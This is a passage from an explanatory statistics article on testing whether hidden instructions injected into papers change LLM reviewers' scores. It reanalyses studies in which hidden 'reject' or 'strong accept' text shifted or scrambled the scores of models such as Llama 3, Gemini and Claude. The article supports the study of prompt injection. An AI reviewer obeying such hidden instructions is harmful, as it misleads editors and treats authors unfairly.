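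Kornbrot (1990), in *The rank difference test*, proposed a version that avoids this requirement. As described in Klamer (2025), *Package 'rankdifferencetest'*, which provides it for R, the test ranks all the scores from both versions together, replaces each score with its rank, and runs the signed-rank test on those ranks. Any numbering that keeps the categories in the same order gives the same ranks and so the same p-value. Kornbrot's example data are the times that 13 people took to solve problems with a drug and with a placebo. Converting the times to speeds changes the result of the ordinary signed-rank test but not that of the rank-difference test.

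For the ten papers there are 20 scores to pool. The single 3 gets rank 1, the five 5s share rank 4, the seven 6s share rank 10, and the seven 8s share rank 17. A rise from 5 to 6 becomes +6, a rise from 6 to 8 becomes +7, and the rise from 3 to 5 becomes only +3. When these differences are ranked in turn, the positive sum is 25 and the negative sum 3. Five sign patterns have a negative sum of 3 or less, which gives 10/128, or 0.078, under any of the three numberings. (Klamer notes that Kornbrot's own test statistic differs slightly from this one, and that using the ordinary signed-rank statistic should be conservative.)

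Kornbrot recommends the rank-difference test for all paired designs unless the scores are on an interval scale and have a known distribution. The test removes the effect of the arbitrary labels, but it makes the gaps between categories depend on the sample. The rise from 3 to 5 gets little weight here because only one score in the pool was a 3. With more weak papers in the experiment, the same rise would get more weight. An experimenter who uses the ordinary test on a scale like ICLR's can at least repeat it with the categories numbered 1 to 6 and report both results.

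### What the null hypothesis is

The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric about zero, so a rise of any size is as likely as a fall of the same size (R Project, *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, R 4.6.0 help page).

This suits an experiment on hidden instructions. If the instruction has no effect, a document's clean and injected scores are two draws from the same distribution. A 6 followed by an 8 is then as likely as an 8 followed by a 6, so the difference is symmetric whatever the shape of that distribution. The distribution can also differ between documents, so one paper can get the same score every time while another varies by three points. Klamer, citing a textbook by Pratt and Gibbons, notes that the differences need not be identically distributed. They must be independent, because otherwise the 128 sign patterns would not be equally likely.

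Many sources describe the null hypothesis differently. The help page for *wilcox.exact*, in the older R package exactRankTests, gives it as a median difference of zero, and *Lesson 20* of a Penn State statistics course calls the procedure a "signed rank test for a median". These descriptions are correct only if the differences are symmetric. Fay notes in *wsrTest function* that a symmetric distribution has the same median and mean, so a test of one is also a test of the other. But a hidden instruction that works will often make the differences asymmetric, for example by raising some papers' scores a lot and leaving others unchanged.

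Suppose that among 100 papers an instruction lowers 40 scores by one point, leaves 20 unchanged and raises 40 by three points. The median difference is zero, but the signed-rank test gives a p-value below 0.0001 because every rise ranks higher than every fall. If instead 75 scores rise by one point and 25 fall by three, the median difference is +1, but the p-value is about 0.24 because the 25 falls have the highest ranks.

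The test's result depends on the averages of pairs of differences. If the average of two randomly drawn differences is more often positive than negative, the positive rank sum tends to be larger than the negative one. In the first example, the average is positive 64% of the time and negative 32% of the time.

The test also doesn't generally show whether the clean and injected scores have the same distribution, although SciPy, a scientific library for Python, first describes the null hypothesis that way before giving the symmetric version. Suppose every clean score is an 8, and the instruction turns half of them into 6s and half into 10s. The clean and injected sets have no scores in common, but the differences are symmetric about zero, so the p-value is 1.

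The opposite can happen too. Suppose that a third of 600 papers move from 5 to 6, a third from 6 to 8 and a third from 8 to 5. There are 200 papers at each of the three scores both before and after, so the two distributions are identical and the mean shift is zero. The signed-rank test still gives a p-value of about 0.018, and it points to a decrease, although two thirds of the papers gained. Rejecting the null is correct, since noise alone would not produce this pattern of moves, but it would be wrong to report that the instruction lowered the typical score.

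A significant result therefore means that the differences are not balanced around zero. The individual differences are needed to tell whether this is because most papers' scores changed a little or a few changed a lot.

### Zero differences

LLM scores are coarse, so many pairs have a difference of zero. Wilcoxon's 1945 paper did not deal with zeros, but Wilcoxon later recommended removing them before ranking, as in the example above.

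*Remarks on Zeros and Ties in the Wilcoxon Signed Rank Procedures* (Pratt, 1959) describes an odd consequence of this. Its example has 13 observations, which could be score differences on a 100-point scale: 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and −18. With the zero removed, the fall of 18 has rank 12, and the exact two-sided p-value is 0.034. If the unchanged paper had lost one point instead, the evidence for an increase should be weaker, but the p-value drops to 0.027. The new fall adds only 1 to the negative sum but raises every other difference by one rank, and most of those differences are positive.

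Pratt's solution ranks the zeros along with the other differences, then leaves their ranks out of both sums. The zero takes rank 1, the other differences take ranks 2 to 13, and the p-value is 0.024. If the paper whose score didn't change loses a point instead, the p-value rises to 0.027, as it should.

In the ten-paper example, the three zeros share rank 2 under Pratt's method, so the sizes 1, 2 and 3 get ranks of 5, 8 and 10. The rank sums change from 26 and 2 to 44 and 5, but the p-value is still 0.0625 because the same eight sign patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one. Readers who compare rank sums from two papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference in the data.

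SciPy describes Pratt's method as the more conservative one, but in Pratt's own example it gives the smaller p-value. Ranking the zeros raises the rank of every other difference by the same amount, so large differences count for less relative to small ones. This lowers the p-value when the few differences that go against the overall direction are large, and raises it when they are small. For example, if seven nonzero differences have sizes 1 to 7 and only those of sizes 1 and 2 are falls, the p-value is 0.078 with zeros removed and 0.125 with three zeros ranked by Pratt's method. When nearly all the differences are zero, the others have almost equal ranks, so the test does little more than count signs.

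Conover (1973), in *On methods of handling ties in the wilcoxon signed-rank test*, compared how efficiently the two methods use large samples and found that each is better in some situations. GraphPad, the maker of the statistics program Prism, points out that the better method depends on a distribution that the experimenter doesn't know. Power alone therefore gives little basis for choosing between them. Pratt's method has the advantage that lowering an injected score can never strengthen the evidence for an increase, as long as no two non-zero differences are the same size. This guarantee fails when differences tie, as they usually do with LLM scores, because a lowered score can create a tie and change the averaged ranks.

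Neither method treats a zero as evidence of no effect. Under Wilcoxon's method, ten papers with three zeros and 1,000 papers with 993 zeros give the same p-value if the seven other differences are the same. The University of Minnesota's *The Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test*, a set of course notes, accepts the removal of zeros for this test but adds that ignoring data in favour of the null "still seems like cheating". One defence of the practice is that a zero favours neither direction, and the test examines only direction. But without the zeros, the p-value can't show how common the effect is, so a report should also give the number of zeros.

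### Exact and approximate p-values

Counting sign patterns one by one soon becomes impractical, since 50 differences have about 10¹⁵ patterns. The Streitberg–Röhmel shift algorithm gets the same answer without listing them. It takes the differences one at a time and counts how many patterns lead to each possible rank sum. Each new difference either leaves a sum unchanged or increases it by that difference's rank.

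Before computers, people used printed tables for small samples and a normal approximation for large ones. The approximation compares the positive rank sum with its expected value under the null, which is half the total rank sum. Each rank r contributes either r or nothing, with equal probability, so it adds r²/4 to the variance. For the ten papers, the expected sum is 14 and the variance is (3 × 2² + 3 × 5² + 7²)/4, or 34. The observed sum of 26 is 12 higher than expected, or 2.06 standard deviations. Some programs first apply a continuity correction, which moves the sum half a point towards its expected value because rank sums change in steps.

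All the shortcuts give the wrong side of 0.05 for these papers:

| Method | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| All 128 sign patterns | 0.0625 |
| Table for seven differences without ties | 0.047 |
| Normal approximation | 0.040 |
| Normal approximation with continuity correction | 0.049 |

The errors are usually smaller with more differences and fewer ties. Wilcoxon's original data include the height differences of 15 pairs of corn plants, with no ties or zeros. SciPy gives an exact p-value of 0.0413 for them and an approximate one of 0.0409. The Minnesota notes have a one-sided example with 12 differences and some ties. The exact p-value there is 0.033, the table that ignores ties gives 0.039, and three forms of the normal approximation range from 0.033 to 0.036.

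The approximation can also produce a p-value that is too large. Test logs from CRAN (2025), the main archive of R packages, include a set of paired data with ties for which the exact p-value is 0.00098 and the approximate one is 0.0038. In *Errors in wilcox family functions*, a message to the R-devel mailing list, a user reported that R's approximate p-values were very distorted.

The method used depends on the program, and in R also on the version. According to an older R Project help page, *wilcox.test*, R by default computes exact p-values only for samples below 50 with no ties. LLM scores almost always have ties, so older versions of R would normally report 0.049 for the ten papers. R 4.6.0, released on 24 April 2026 (Hyde, 2026, *What's New in R 4.6.0?*), handles ties exactly in samples below 50 and reports 0.0625. The same script run on the same scores can therefore give a significant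 result before an update and a non-significant one after it.

R is also changing how it treats zeros. According to the R Project's current help source, R has used Pratt's method for exact p-values since version 4.6.0 and will use it for approximate ones from version 4.7.0. The *Wilcoxon Signed Rank Test* page in the documentation for JMP, a commercial statistics program, also describes Pratt's method, with exact p-values for up to 20 observations. Prism lets users choose how to handle zeros.

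SciPy removes zeros by default. When there are ties or zeros, it goes through all the sign patterns for up to 13 pairs and uses the normal approximation for more. Pairs with a zero difference count toward this limit. The ten papers have a p-value of 0.0625, but adding four papers whose scores did not change brings the total to 14, so SciPy switches to the approximation and the p-value falls to 0.040, which makes the instruction's effect significant. The limit is a compromise between speed and accuracy. SciPy's documentation warns that the approximation may be inaccurate above it and suggests a permutation test, which samples sign patterns at random. The "exact" option does not solve the problem, because it ignores ties and zeros.

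The signed-rank p-value can depend on the software. In the R-help mailing-list discussion *The three routines in R that calculate the wilcoxon signed-rank test give different p-values*, a user had run the same data through three R functions and two commercial programs and got several answers. The replies traced the differences to continuity corrections and the handling of zeros. To reproduce a result reported only as "Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p = 0.049", a reader would also need to know the program and version, how it treated zeros, and whether the p-value is exact.

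Scores with decimals, such as averages over several runs, can also cause ranking errors. Computers store most decimals inexactly, so two differences that should both be 0.05 can differ in the seventeenth decimal place and get different ranks. In SciPy's example with four pairs, this changes a p-value from 0.5 to 0.5625. The simplest fix is to round the differences before the test. The R Project (2026) announced in May that the development version of wilcox.test will by default treat almost equal differences as ties and almost zero differences as zeros.

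### The Hodges–Lehmann estimate

The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is the estimate of the shift that goes with the signed-rank test. It is the median of the averages of every possible pair of differences, including each difference paired with itself. It estimates the pseudomedian, which is the median of the average of two randomly drawn differences. If the differences are symmetric, the pseudomedian equals the ordinary median.

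Ten differences have 55 such averages. Their median, the 28th in order, is 1.0, so the Hodges–Lehmann estimate equals the mean shift here. The estimate is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean is. If paper 9's score had risen from 5 to 10 instead of to 8, the mean shift would be 1.2, but the estimate and the p-value would not change.

Counting in nine places from each end of the same ordered list of averages gives a confidence interval of 0 to 2.0, with a confidence level of about 95%. The estimate and the interval both depend on the numbers used to label the categories, as the p-value does. If the categories are numbered 1 to 6, the estimate is half a category.

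Zeros should stay in this calculation even when the test leaves them out. Dropping the three unchanged papers would raise the estimate from 1.0 to 1.5, which describes only the papers whose scores changed. The Minnesota notes argue that the estimate should be computed the same way with or without ties and zeros, and criticise older R functions that changed their method when either was present. An experimenter can avoid the problem by computing the averages directly, which takes a line or two of code.

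If the zero differences are kept, the Hodges–Lehmann estimate can be zero even when many scores change. When a share z of the differences are zero, about z² of the pairwise averages are zero. Once z passes 71%, that is more than half of the averages, so their median, which is the estimate, is also zero. Suppose an instruction raises the scores of 40 of 200 papers by two points and leaves the other 160 unchanged. The signed-rank p-value is far below 0.001 and the mean shift is +0.4, but the Hodges–Lehmann estimate is exactly zero. The estimate is designed to discount a minority of unusual differences, which is useful when they are errors, but here it discounts the 40 papers that show the effect.

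## What have studies using the signed-rank test found, and what did the test miss?

Two studies published in December 2025 used the signed-rank test to compare clean and injected scores. Each reports a non-significant result for a condition in which many papers' scores or verdicts changed.

### An instruction to reject, in four languages

Theocharopoulos and colleagues used 484 papers in their experiment, all accepted by ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The hidden instruction to reject the paper was in English, Japanese, Chinese or Arabic. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, ran on a laptop at temperature zero and scored each version once. It received only the first 6,000 characters of each paper, about a thousand words.

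| | English | Japanese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift in score | −6.16 | −5.20 | −4.20 | −0.05 |
| Median shift | −6 | −5 | −4 | 0 |
| Signed-rank p-value | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | not significant |
| Outcome changed | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.3% | 37.0% |
| Decision harsher | 99.2% | 99.0% | 88.0% | 19.8% |
| Accept to non-accept | 52.5% | 52.3% | 51.9% | 18.4% |
| Accept to strong reject | 52.5% | 42.4% | 22.1% | 0.0% |

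The signed-rank test adds very little for English, Japanese and Chinese. The shift is already obvious when 480 of 484 decisions become harsher, and the p-value, which is "< 0.001" for all three languages, doesn't show that the English shift is two points larger than the Chinese one.

The paper doesn't report the average clean score, but it must have been above 6 out of 10 for the average to fall by 6.16 under the English instruction. That instruction may have pushed most papers' scores to the bottom of the scale. If so, the size of the drop depends on how high the scores started, and a stronger instruction could not have lowered them much further.

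### Changes that cancel

Only the Arabic result was in doubt. The percentages correspond to 179 papers whose outcome changed, of which 96 received a harsher decision and, by subtraction, 83 a more lenient one. Opposite changes cancel in the signed-rank test much as they do in a mean, so a non-significant result means only that neither direction clearly prevailed. If the instruction had not affected the model and there had been no run-to-run noise, all 484 differences would have been zero. SciPy can't compute its usual approximate p-value when every difference is zero, because there is nothing left to rank.

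The figure of 83 assumes that the 37.0% counts decisions, as in the paper's formula. The Chinese results suggest that it may count scores instead, as in the column heading. If the column counts decisions, about 50 papers got a more favourable decision from an instruction to reject them, even though the average score fell by more than four points. If it counts scores, those 50 papers could have lost points without dropping to a lower decision, and the number of papers that the Arabic text helped is unknown. However, the paper's discussion supports the first reading, since it describes the Arabic changes as decisions that moved in both directions.

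On either reading, some score increases and decreases likely cancelled out. A mean shift of −0.05 across 484 papers is a net loss of about 24 points. If each of the 96 papers with a harsher decision lost at least one point, the other papers must have gained at least 72 points in total.

Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 follows instructions less reliably in Arabic because developers train models mostly in English. That could explain why the average didn't fall, but it doesn't explain why so many papers' scores changed. The model may have reacted to unfamiliar text, whatever it said. The PDF parser may have garbled the Arabic, which runs from right to left. The inserted text also pushed a little of each paper past the 6,000-character cutoff. Without a sham version containing neutral Arabic text, the experiment can't separate these causes.

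Noise alone can produce the same pattern of many changes and almost no shift in the overall score. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the procedure unchanged. The outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) differed on 105 prompts. Of these, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the overall score rose only from 52.8 to 54.0 on a 100-point scale. Across three such runs, an average of 21.2% of outcomes differed between each pair of runs.

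That rate doesn't apply directly to Llama 3. When Yorke asked for a verdict without any reasoning, only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes changed on a rerun, and Theocharopoulos and colleagues also asked for only a score and a decision. So 37.0% looks high for noise alone, though only a clean rerun with the same model could confirm that.

Yorke's way of handling the problem would suit experiments on hidden text. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed 26.9% of outcomes but moved the overall score by only half a point. Yorke subtracted the average rate at which outcomes changed when each set of instructions was rerun, leaving an excess of 6.7 percentage points. An injection experiment could similarly take the share of papers whose scores change between the clean and injected versions and subtract the share whose scores change on reruns.

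### What the percentages divide by

The Arabic instruction moved 18.4% of papers from accept to non-accept. This rate, like the English one, is a share of all 484 papers, so the share of acceptances the instruction reversed is probably higher. The study doesn't report how many clean papers the model accepted, though the English results allow a good guess.

Under the English instruction, 254 papers lost acceptance, and all but four of the 484 got a harsher decision. A paper could therefore have stayed accepted only if it was one of those four or dropped from strong accept to accept. If no paper made that drop, the model had accepted between 254 and 258 clean papers, and the English instruction reversed at least 98% of the acceptances. The 89 papers that lost acceptance under the Arabic instruction would then be about 35% of those accepted. This is an inference from rounded percentages, but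 an accepted paper's risk of losing acceptance under the Arabic instruction was probably much closer to a third than to a fifth.

Nearly all of the 96 harsher decisions took away an acceptance. If most of the 83 more lenient decisions granted one, then about a third of the accepted papers lost acceptance and about a third of the others gained it, and these changes nearly cancelled out in the overall acceptance rate.

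The same estimate explains why the accept-to-non-accept rates for English, Japanese and Chinese are almost equal. Each instruction reversed nearly every acceptance, so the rates were too close to their maximum to show a difference between the languages. But among papers that lost acceptance, the share that dropped to strong reject was 100% for English, 81% for Japanese and 43% for Chinese.

An average rise also looks larger when it leaves out the papers whose scores did not rise. *MMReview* (Gao, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested a hidden request for praise on 176 papers and described a typical rise of one to two points, averaged over only the papers whose scores rose. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, 18.75% of scores rose by an average of one point and none fell, so the mean shift over all papers was 0.19 points.

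### Working out the number of changed scores from W

In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues (2025) collected 400 papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2024, half accepted and half rejected. They hid a request for strong acceptance on every page and had three models score each paper from 1 to 10 with and without the request. They report the test statistic W, which in SciPy's two-sided test is the smaller of the two rank sums.

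The number of changed scores isn't reported, but readers can work it out from W and the p-value. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 200 ICLR papers, W was 3,293 and p was 0.902. If n differences are not zero, their ranks add up to n(n + 1)/2, with or without ties. W is the smaller rank sum, so it can't be more than half of that total. For n = 114, half the total is 3,277.5, which is less than 3,293, so at least 115 scores must have changed.

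The reported p-value of 0.902 rules out more than 115 changes. Hornik's R help page, *Distribution of the Wilcoxon Signed Rank Statistic*, gives the variance of W under the null hypothesis as n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24 when there are no ties. With n = 115, the expected value of W is 3,335 and the standard deviation is about 358. The observed W is 42 below the expected value, or 0.12 standard deviations, which gives a p-value of about 0.91. With n = 116, W would be 100 below the expected value and the p-value would be about 0.78. Ties reduce the variance a little, and if around 80 of the 115 changes were of exactly one point, the p-value would be the reported 0.902.

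Of the 200 papers, 115 got a different score, while the mean rose from 4.48 to 4.49. The signed-rank test's two rank sums were 3,293 and 3,377.

This calculation assumes that the software dropped the zero differences, as SciPy does by default, but Bonifazi and colleagues don't name their software. If it used Pratt's method, which also ranks the zeros, the same W would imply only 37 changed scores and a p-value of about 0.894, a slightly worse match for the reported one. The table's approximate counts for all six comparisons also assume that the zeros were dropped.

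| Model and conference | Clean mean | Injected mean | W | p | Scores changed (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ICLR | 5.54 | 5.86 | 3,431.5 | 0.0004 | 142 |
| GPT-4o mini, NeurIPS | 5.51 | 5.83 | 2,879 | 0.0005 | 131 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, ICLR | 4.37 | 4.82 | 1,173.5 | 0.00002 | 95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, NeurIPS | 4.72 | 5.12 | 1,050 | 0.0008 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ICLR | 4.48 | 4.49 | 3,293 | 0.90 | 115 |
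| Gemini 2.0 Flash, NeurIPS | 4.89 | 4.79 | 3,303 | 0.18 | 123 |

Bonifazi and colleagues conclude that the hidden text does not deceive Gemini 2.0 Flash but does affect Gemini 1.5 Flash. Yet more of Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores changed at both conferences. Its scores may be noisier, or the instruction may have raised some papers' scores and lowered others. The experiment did not score the clean papers a second time, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

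The only hint about noise is a discrepancy in Gemini 1.5 Flash's mean clean score on NeurIPS papers, which is 4.72 in the table above but 4.87 where the paper compares the models with human reviewers. The paper doesn't explain the gap. If the researchers scored the clean papers twice, noise moved the mean by 0.15. If they left out papers with a missing score, the comparison covers fewer than 200 pairs.

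They also write that the p-value for Gemini 2.0 Flash "confirms the null hypothesis". A high p-value can't do that, because a small or inconsistent effect may also fail to reach significance. *Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (2025) tests how altered papers, reviews and rebuttals affect LLM judgments. When the signed-rank test finds no significant difference, the paper runs an equivalence test to see whether the mean difference is small enough to ignore. This is a better basis for claiming there was no shift, but it would still not have revealed the 115 changed scores, because the changes also cancel out in the mean.

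W can also be used to work out which test somebody ran. Bonifazi and colleagues compared human and model scores, and they name the signed-rank test in the methods and the table caption but the rank-sum test in the text. They report a statistic of 7,736.5 and a p-value of 0.048 for GPT-4o mini on ICLR papers. The usual rank-sum statistic for two groups of 200 has an expected value of 20,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,160, so 7,736.5 would have given a p-value of practically zero. A signed-rank test with 192 non-zero differences gives 0.048 for the same statistic. They therefore seem to have run the signed-rank test, which was the right one because the humans and the model had scored the same papers.

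### Requests for praise that lower the score

After Bonifazi and colleagues added the hidden request, GPT-4o mini gave one ICLR paper a 1 and another a 3. They read the reviews and found that the model had detected the inserted text in the first paper and lowered its score because of it. One review can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to assume that a request for praise can only raise scores.

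Gao and colleagues report rises and falls separately, and for two of their models the falls outnumber the rises. With text-only input, Claude Sonnet 4 raised the scores of 21 papers and lowered those of 45. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven in either direction would have a probability of about 0.004. A one-sided test for an increase would have given a p-value above 0.99, and a researcher could have reported that the instruction had no effect. When the model also received the papers' figures and tables as images, it raised 17 scores and lowered 37.

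DeepSeek-R1 raised 28 scores and lowered 40, an imbalance that could easily be due to chance. These changes affected 39% of the papers, but the mean shift was only about −0.1, so someone who saw only the mean would probably call the model resistant to hidden text.

### Large rises for a few papers

The signed-rank test can also miss an effect when hidden text helps only a few papers but helps them a lot. Bonifazi and colleagues also asked the models to recommend rejection and give a low score, then checked whether the hidden request for acceptance could counteract this. It raised GPT-4o mini's mean score on ICLR papers from 4.03 to 4.54, with a p-value far below 0.001. Gemini 1.5 Flash's mean rose from 3.17 to 3.36 (p = 0.095), so they treat the difference as not statistically significant.

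The spread of the Gemini scores suggests otherwise. Their standard deviation almost doubled, from 0.44 to 0.85, and their skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is, rose from 0.81 to 3.01. Most papers apparently stayed near 3 while a few got much higher scores. Even if the two sets of scores were completely uncorrelated, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the mean shift across 200 papers would run from 0.06 to 0.32, which excludes zero. Because the signed-rank test uses ranks, a few big jumps count for less than they do in the mean. (Another table in the paper gives the first mean as 3.82, which would turn the rise into a fall. The value of 3.17 is more likely, because the text says that the model gave many of these papers a 3.)

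A few big jumps hardly change the typical paper's score, but they would matter to an editor who uses the model to screen out weak submissions.

### The same model in another experiment

The result for Gemini 2.0 Flash also doesn't hold in other set-ups. Choi and colleagues tested the same model on four variants of a urology paper, with 30 runs per condition. Hidden text raised its mean score from 2.50 to 5.00, the top of their five-point scale. A stricter reviewing prompt did not reduce the rise, which was then 2.98 points. Bonifazi and colleagues had also asked for rigorous reviewing, so strictness probably doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ. The studies also differed in the wording of the hidden text, the scale and the choice of papers, any of which might explain it.

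Newer models still differ widely. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which covers papers with a clean score below 8, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised between 74% and 79% of scores at each of three conferences after a hidden request for praise. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised between 9% and 13%. Li and colleagues don't report how many scores fell, so Claude Haiku 4.5 may have mostly ignored the instruction, or it may have lowered as many scores as it raised. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 raised 12% of scores and lowered twice as many.

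## Which tests fit other kinds of scores and designs?

The signed-rank test needs one score for each version of each document, and score differences that an experimenter can sensibly rank. Many experiments produce other data, such as averages over several runs, accept or reject verdicts, or scores for five versions of the same paper. The table lists tests for these cases, all of which require the documents to be independent of one another.

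| What the experiment records | Test | Null hypothesis | When it fails or misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged or fine-grained scores | Paired t-test | The mean difference is zero | Few differences are non-zero, or a few are extreme |
| Averaged or fine-grained scores | Sign-flip permutation test | A rise is as likely as a fall of the same size | Rises and falls cancel in the mean |
| Coarse scores with rankable differences | Signed-rank test | The differences are symmetric about zero | The gaps between categories are arbitrary |
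| Coarse scores with many zeros | Sign test | Rises and falls are equally likely | The sizes of the changes matter |
| Coarse scores, one or more runs | Ordinal mixed model | The average shift on an underlying scale is zero | There are few documents, or the spread changes too |
| Accept or reject | McNemar's test | Flips in the two directions are equally likely | Flips cancel |
| Three or more verdicts | Stuart–Maxwell test | Each verdict is equally common in both versions | Papers move but the totals stay the same |
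| Three or more verdicts | Bowker's test | Each move is as common as its reverse | Some moves are rare |
| Three or more versions | Friedman's test | No version tends to rank higher than another | The question is which versions differ |
| Several versions or runs | Linear mixed model | The mean effect is zero | The model wrongly gives every document the same effect |

### Averaged and fine-grained scores

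The paired t-test divides the mean score difference by its standard error and compares the ratio with a t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. For the ten papers in the signed-rank example, the mean difference is 1.0 and the standard error is 0.39. The ratio is 2.54 and the two-sided p-value is 0.032, about half the signed-rank test's 0.0625.

This p-value is exact only if the differences follow a bell curve. With enough documents, the mean difference follows one anyway, and *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) puts the threshold at about 30 observations. LLM scores can need far more because most differences may be zero. Suppose an instruction raises the scores of 5 papers out of 200 by five points each and leaves the rest unchanged. The t-test gives a p-value of 0.025. But if the instruction had no effect, five changes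 would all go in the same direction one time in 16, so the p-value should be 0.0625.

The sign-flip permutation test gives that answer because it doesn't rely on a bell curve. It works like the signed-rank test but uses the sizes of the differences instead of their ranks. It swaps the clean and injected scores in every possible combination of documents, or in a large random sample of combinations, which reverses the signs of those documents' differences. The p-value is the share of combinations whose mean difference is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For the ten papers, that share is 8 of 128, so p is again 0.0625.

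The swap works for any summary of the scores, including a median or the share of papers above a threshold. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a software framework for evaluating language models, recommends permutation for metrics that have no standard test.

The result of a permutation test applies only to the judge model that produced the scores. *Autorubric* (2026) ran this test on 65 questions to compare two research assistants, Gemini DeepResearch and OpenAI DeepResearch. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, Gemini's lead was 0.073 and p was 0.003. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the lead was 0.039 and p was 0.219. The lead was statistically significant with only one judge, but the two confidence intervals overlap considerably, so these results don't show that the judges disagree.

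*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) compared tests by simulation, using 20 to 100 items per data set. The table shows each test's false positive rate (the target is 5%) and how often it detected a real difference of 0.2 or 0.4 standard deviations.

| Test | False positives, scores from 0 to 1 | Detected, scores from 0 to 1 | False positives, five-point scale | Detected, five-point scale |
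|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 4.9% | 54.2% | 4.7% | 49.2% |
| Signed-rank | 4.8% | 53.7% | 4.1% | 47.2% |
| Sign-flip permutation | 4.8% | 54.1% | 2.7% | 43.2% |
| Sign test | 3.2% | 43.9% | 2.5% | 40.8% |

The t-test and the signed-rank test hardly differ in these simulations. Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test partly because it is slightly more cautious in small samples and more familiar. But the simulations shift a whole set of scores up or down, while hidden text may raise a few papers' scores a lot, in which case the choice of test matters more.

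### Coarse scores with many zeros

The sign test uses only the direction of each change. Scores rose for six of the ten papers, fell for one and stayed the same for three. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, would have a probability of 16/128, so the p-value is 0.125.

Renumbering the ICLR categories from 1 to 6 shows what the sign test gains by ignoring size:

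| Test on the ten papers | p, ICLR numbers | p, numbered 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.032 | 0.051 |
| Sign-flip permutation | 0.0625 | 0.109 |
| Signed-rank | 0.0625 | 0.109 |
| Sign test | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Welch's t-test (unpaired) | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Mann–Whitney (unpaired) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The t-test result is significant with one set of labels and not with the other. The sign test depends only on the order of the categories, so relabelling them in the same order can't change its result. But it has less power, because it counts a rise from strong reject to strong accept the same as a rise from 5 to 6.

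The tests in the last two rows, Welch's t-test and the Mann–Whitney test (also called the rank-sum test), are the wrong choice because they treat the ten papers as if they were twenty different papers. Neither test uses the pairing between clean and injected scores, so shuffling the injected column would not change either result.

Statisticians disagree about zeros here too. The calculation above drops them, but Demšar argues that they support the null hypothesis and should be split evenly between the two sides, with one discarded if their number is odd. That makes the count seven to two and raises p to 0.18. The choice can decide the result of a large experiment. If the scores of 7 papers out of 1,000 rise and none fall, the p-value is 0.016 without the zeros and about 0.85 with them split. Splitting the zeros brings the test closer to measuring whether the instruction usually works, but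 an estimate of how many papers changed would measure that better.

An ordinal model is a more ambitious way to avoid arbitrary labels. It assumes that each score comes from a position on a continuous underlying scale, which thresholds θ₁, θ₂ and so on divide into categories. If positions follow a bell curve with mean μ and a standard deviation of one, then

P(score is in category k or lower) = Φ(θₖ − μ)

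where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The software estimates the thresholds from the data, so the gaps between categories need not be equal. The hidden instruction adds an amount to μ, and the null hypothesis is that this amount is zero on average. In a mixed model, each document also has its own starting level, which takes the place of pairing.

The main argument for such models is that treating ordinal data from a single item as ordinary numbers can produce false positives, hide real effects and even reverse an effect's direction. According to *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024), the psychologists Liddell and Kruschke showed this in a paper.

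The average score can fall even when the underlying mean rises, if an instruction also changes the spread. For example, suppose a five-point scale has thresholds at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The clean versions have an underlying mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the injected versions have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 2. The underlying mean is 0.3 higher for the injected versions, but their average score is 4.13, compared with 4.48 for the clean ones, because the scale cuts off the high values at 5 and records the low ones in full. An ordinal model detects the rise only if it estimates the spread separately for each version, and many standard ordinal models don't.

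The underlying mean isn't obviously the better measure, because the scale beneath the scores is itself arbitrary. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) cites work showing that ordinal models have the same kind of problem when researchers compare means. In the example, stretching the lower end of the underlying scale would make the clean mean higher again, though it could not change the order of the medians. Also, an editor who uses an LLM receives the printed score, which did fall.

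Researchers also disagree about which data need ordinal regression. Syiem and Velloso (2026), who argue for its use in human–computer interaction research in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, report wide agreement that responses to a single question should not be analyzed with models for ordinary numbers, but a long dispute about totals and averages over several questions. An LLM's overall rating is a single response, while the 35-point totals that Sahoo and colleagues used are disputed because they add up seven criteria. *A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) notes that the model may be impossible to fit when there are many score levels, because each level needs its own threshold. A 100-point essay grade is better suited to a t-test or a permutation test.

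### Accept or reject

Suppose a model judges 200 papers and its acceptances rise from 110 to 128 when the papers contain a hidden instruction.

| | Accepted, injected | Rejected, injected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, clean | 98 | 12 | 110 |
| Rejected, clean | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 128 | 72 | 200 |

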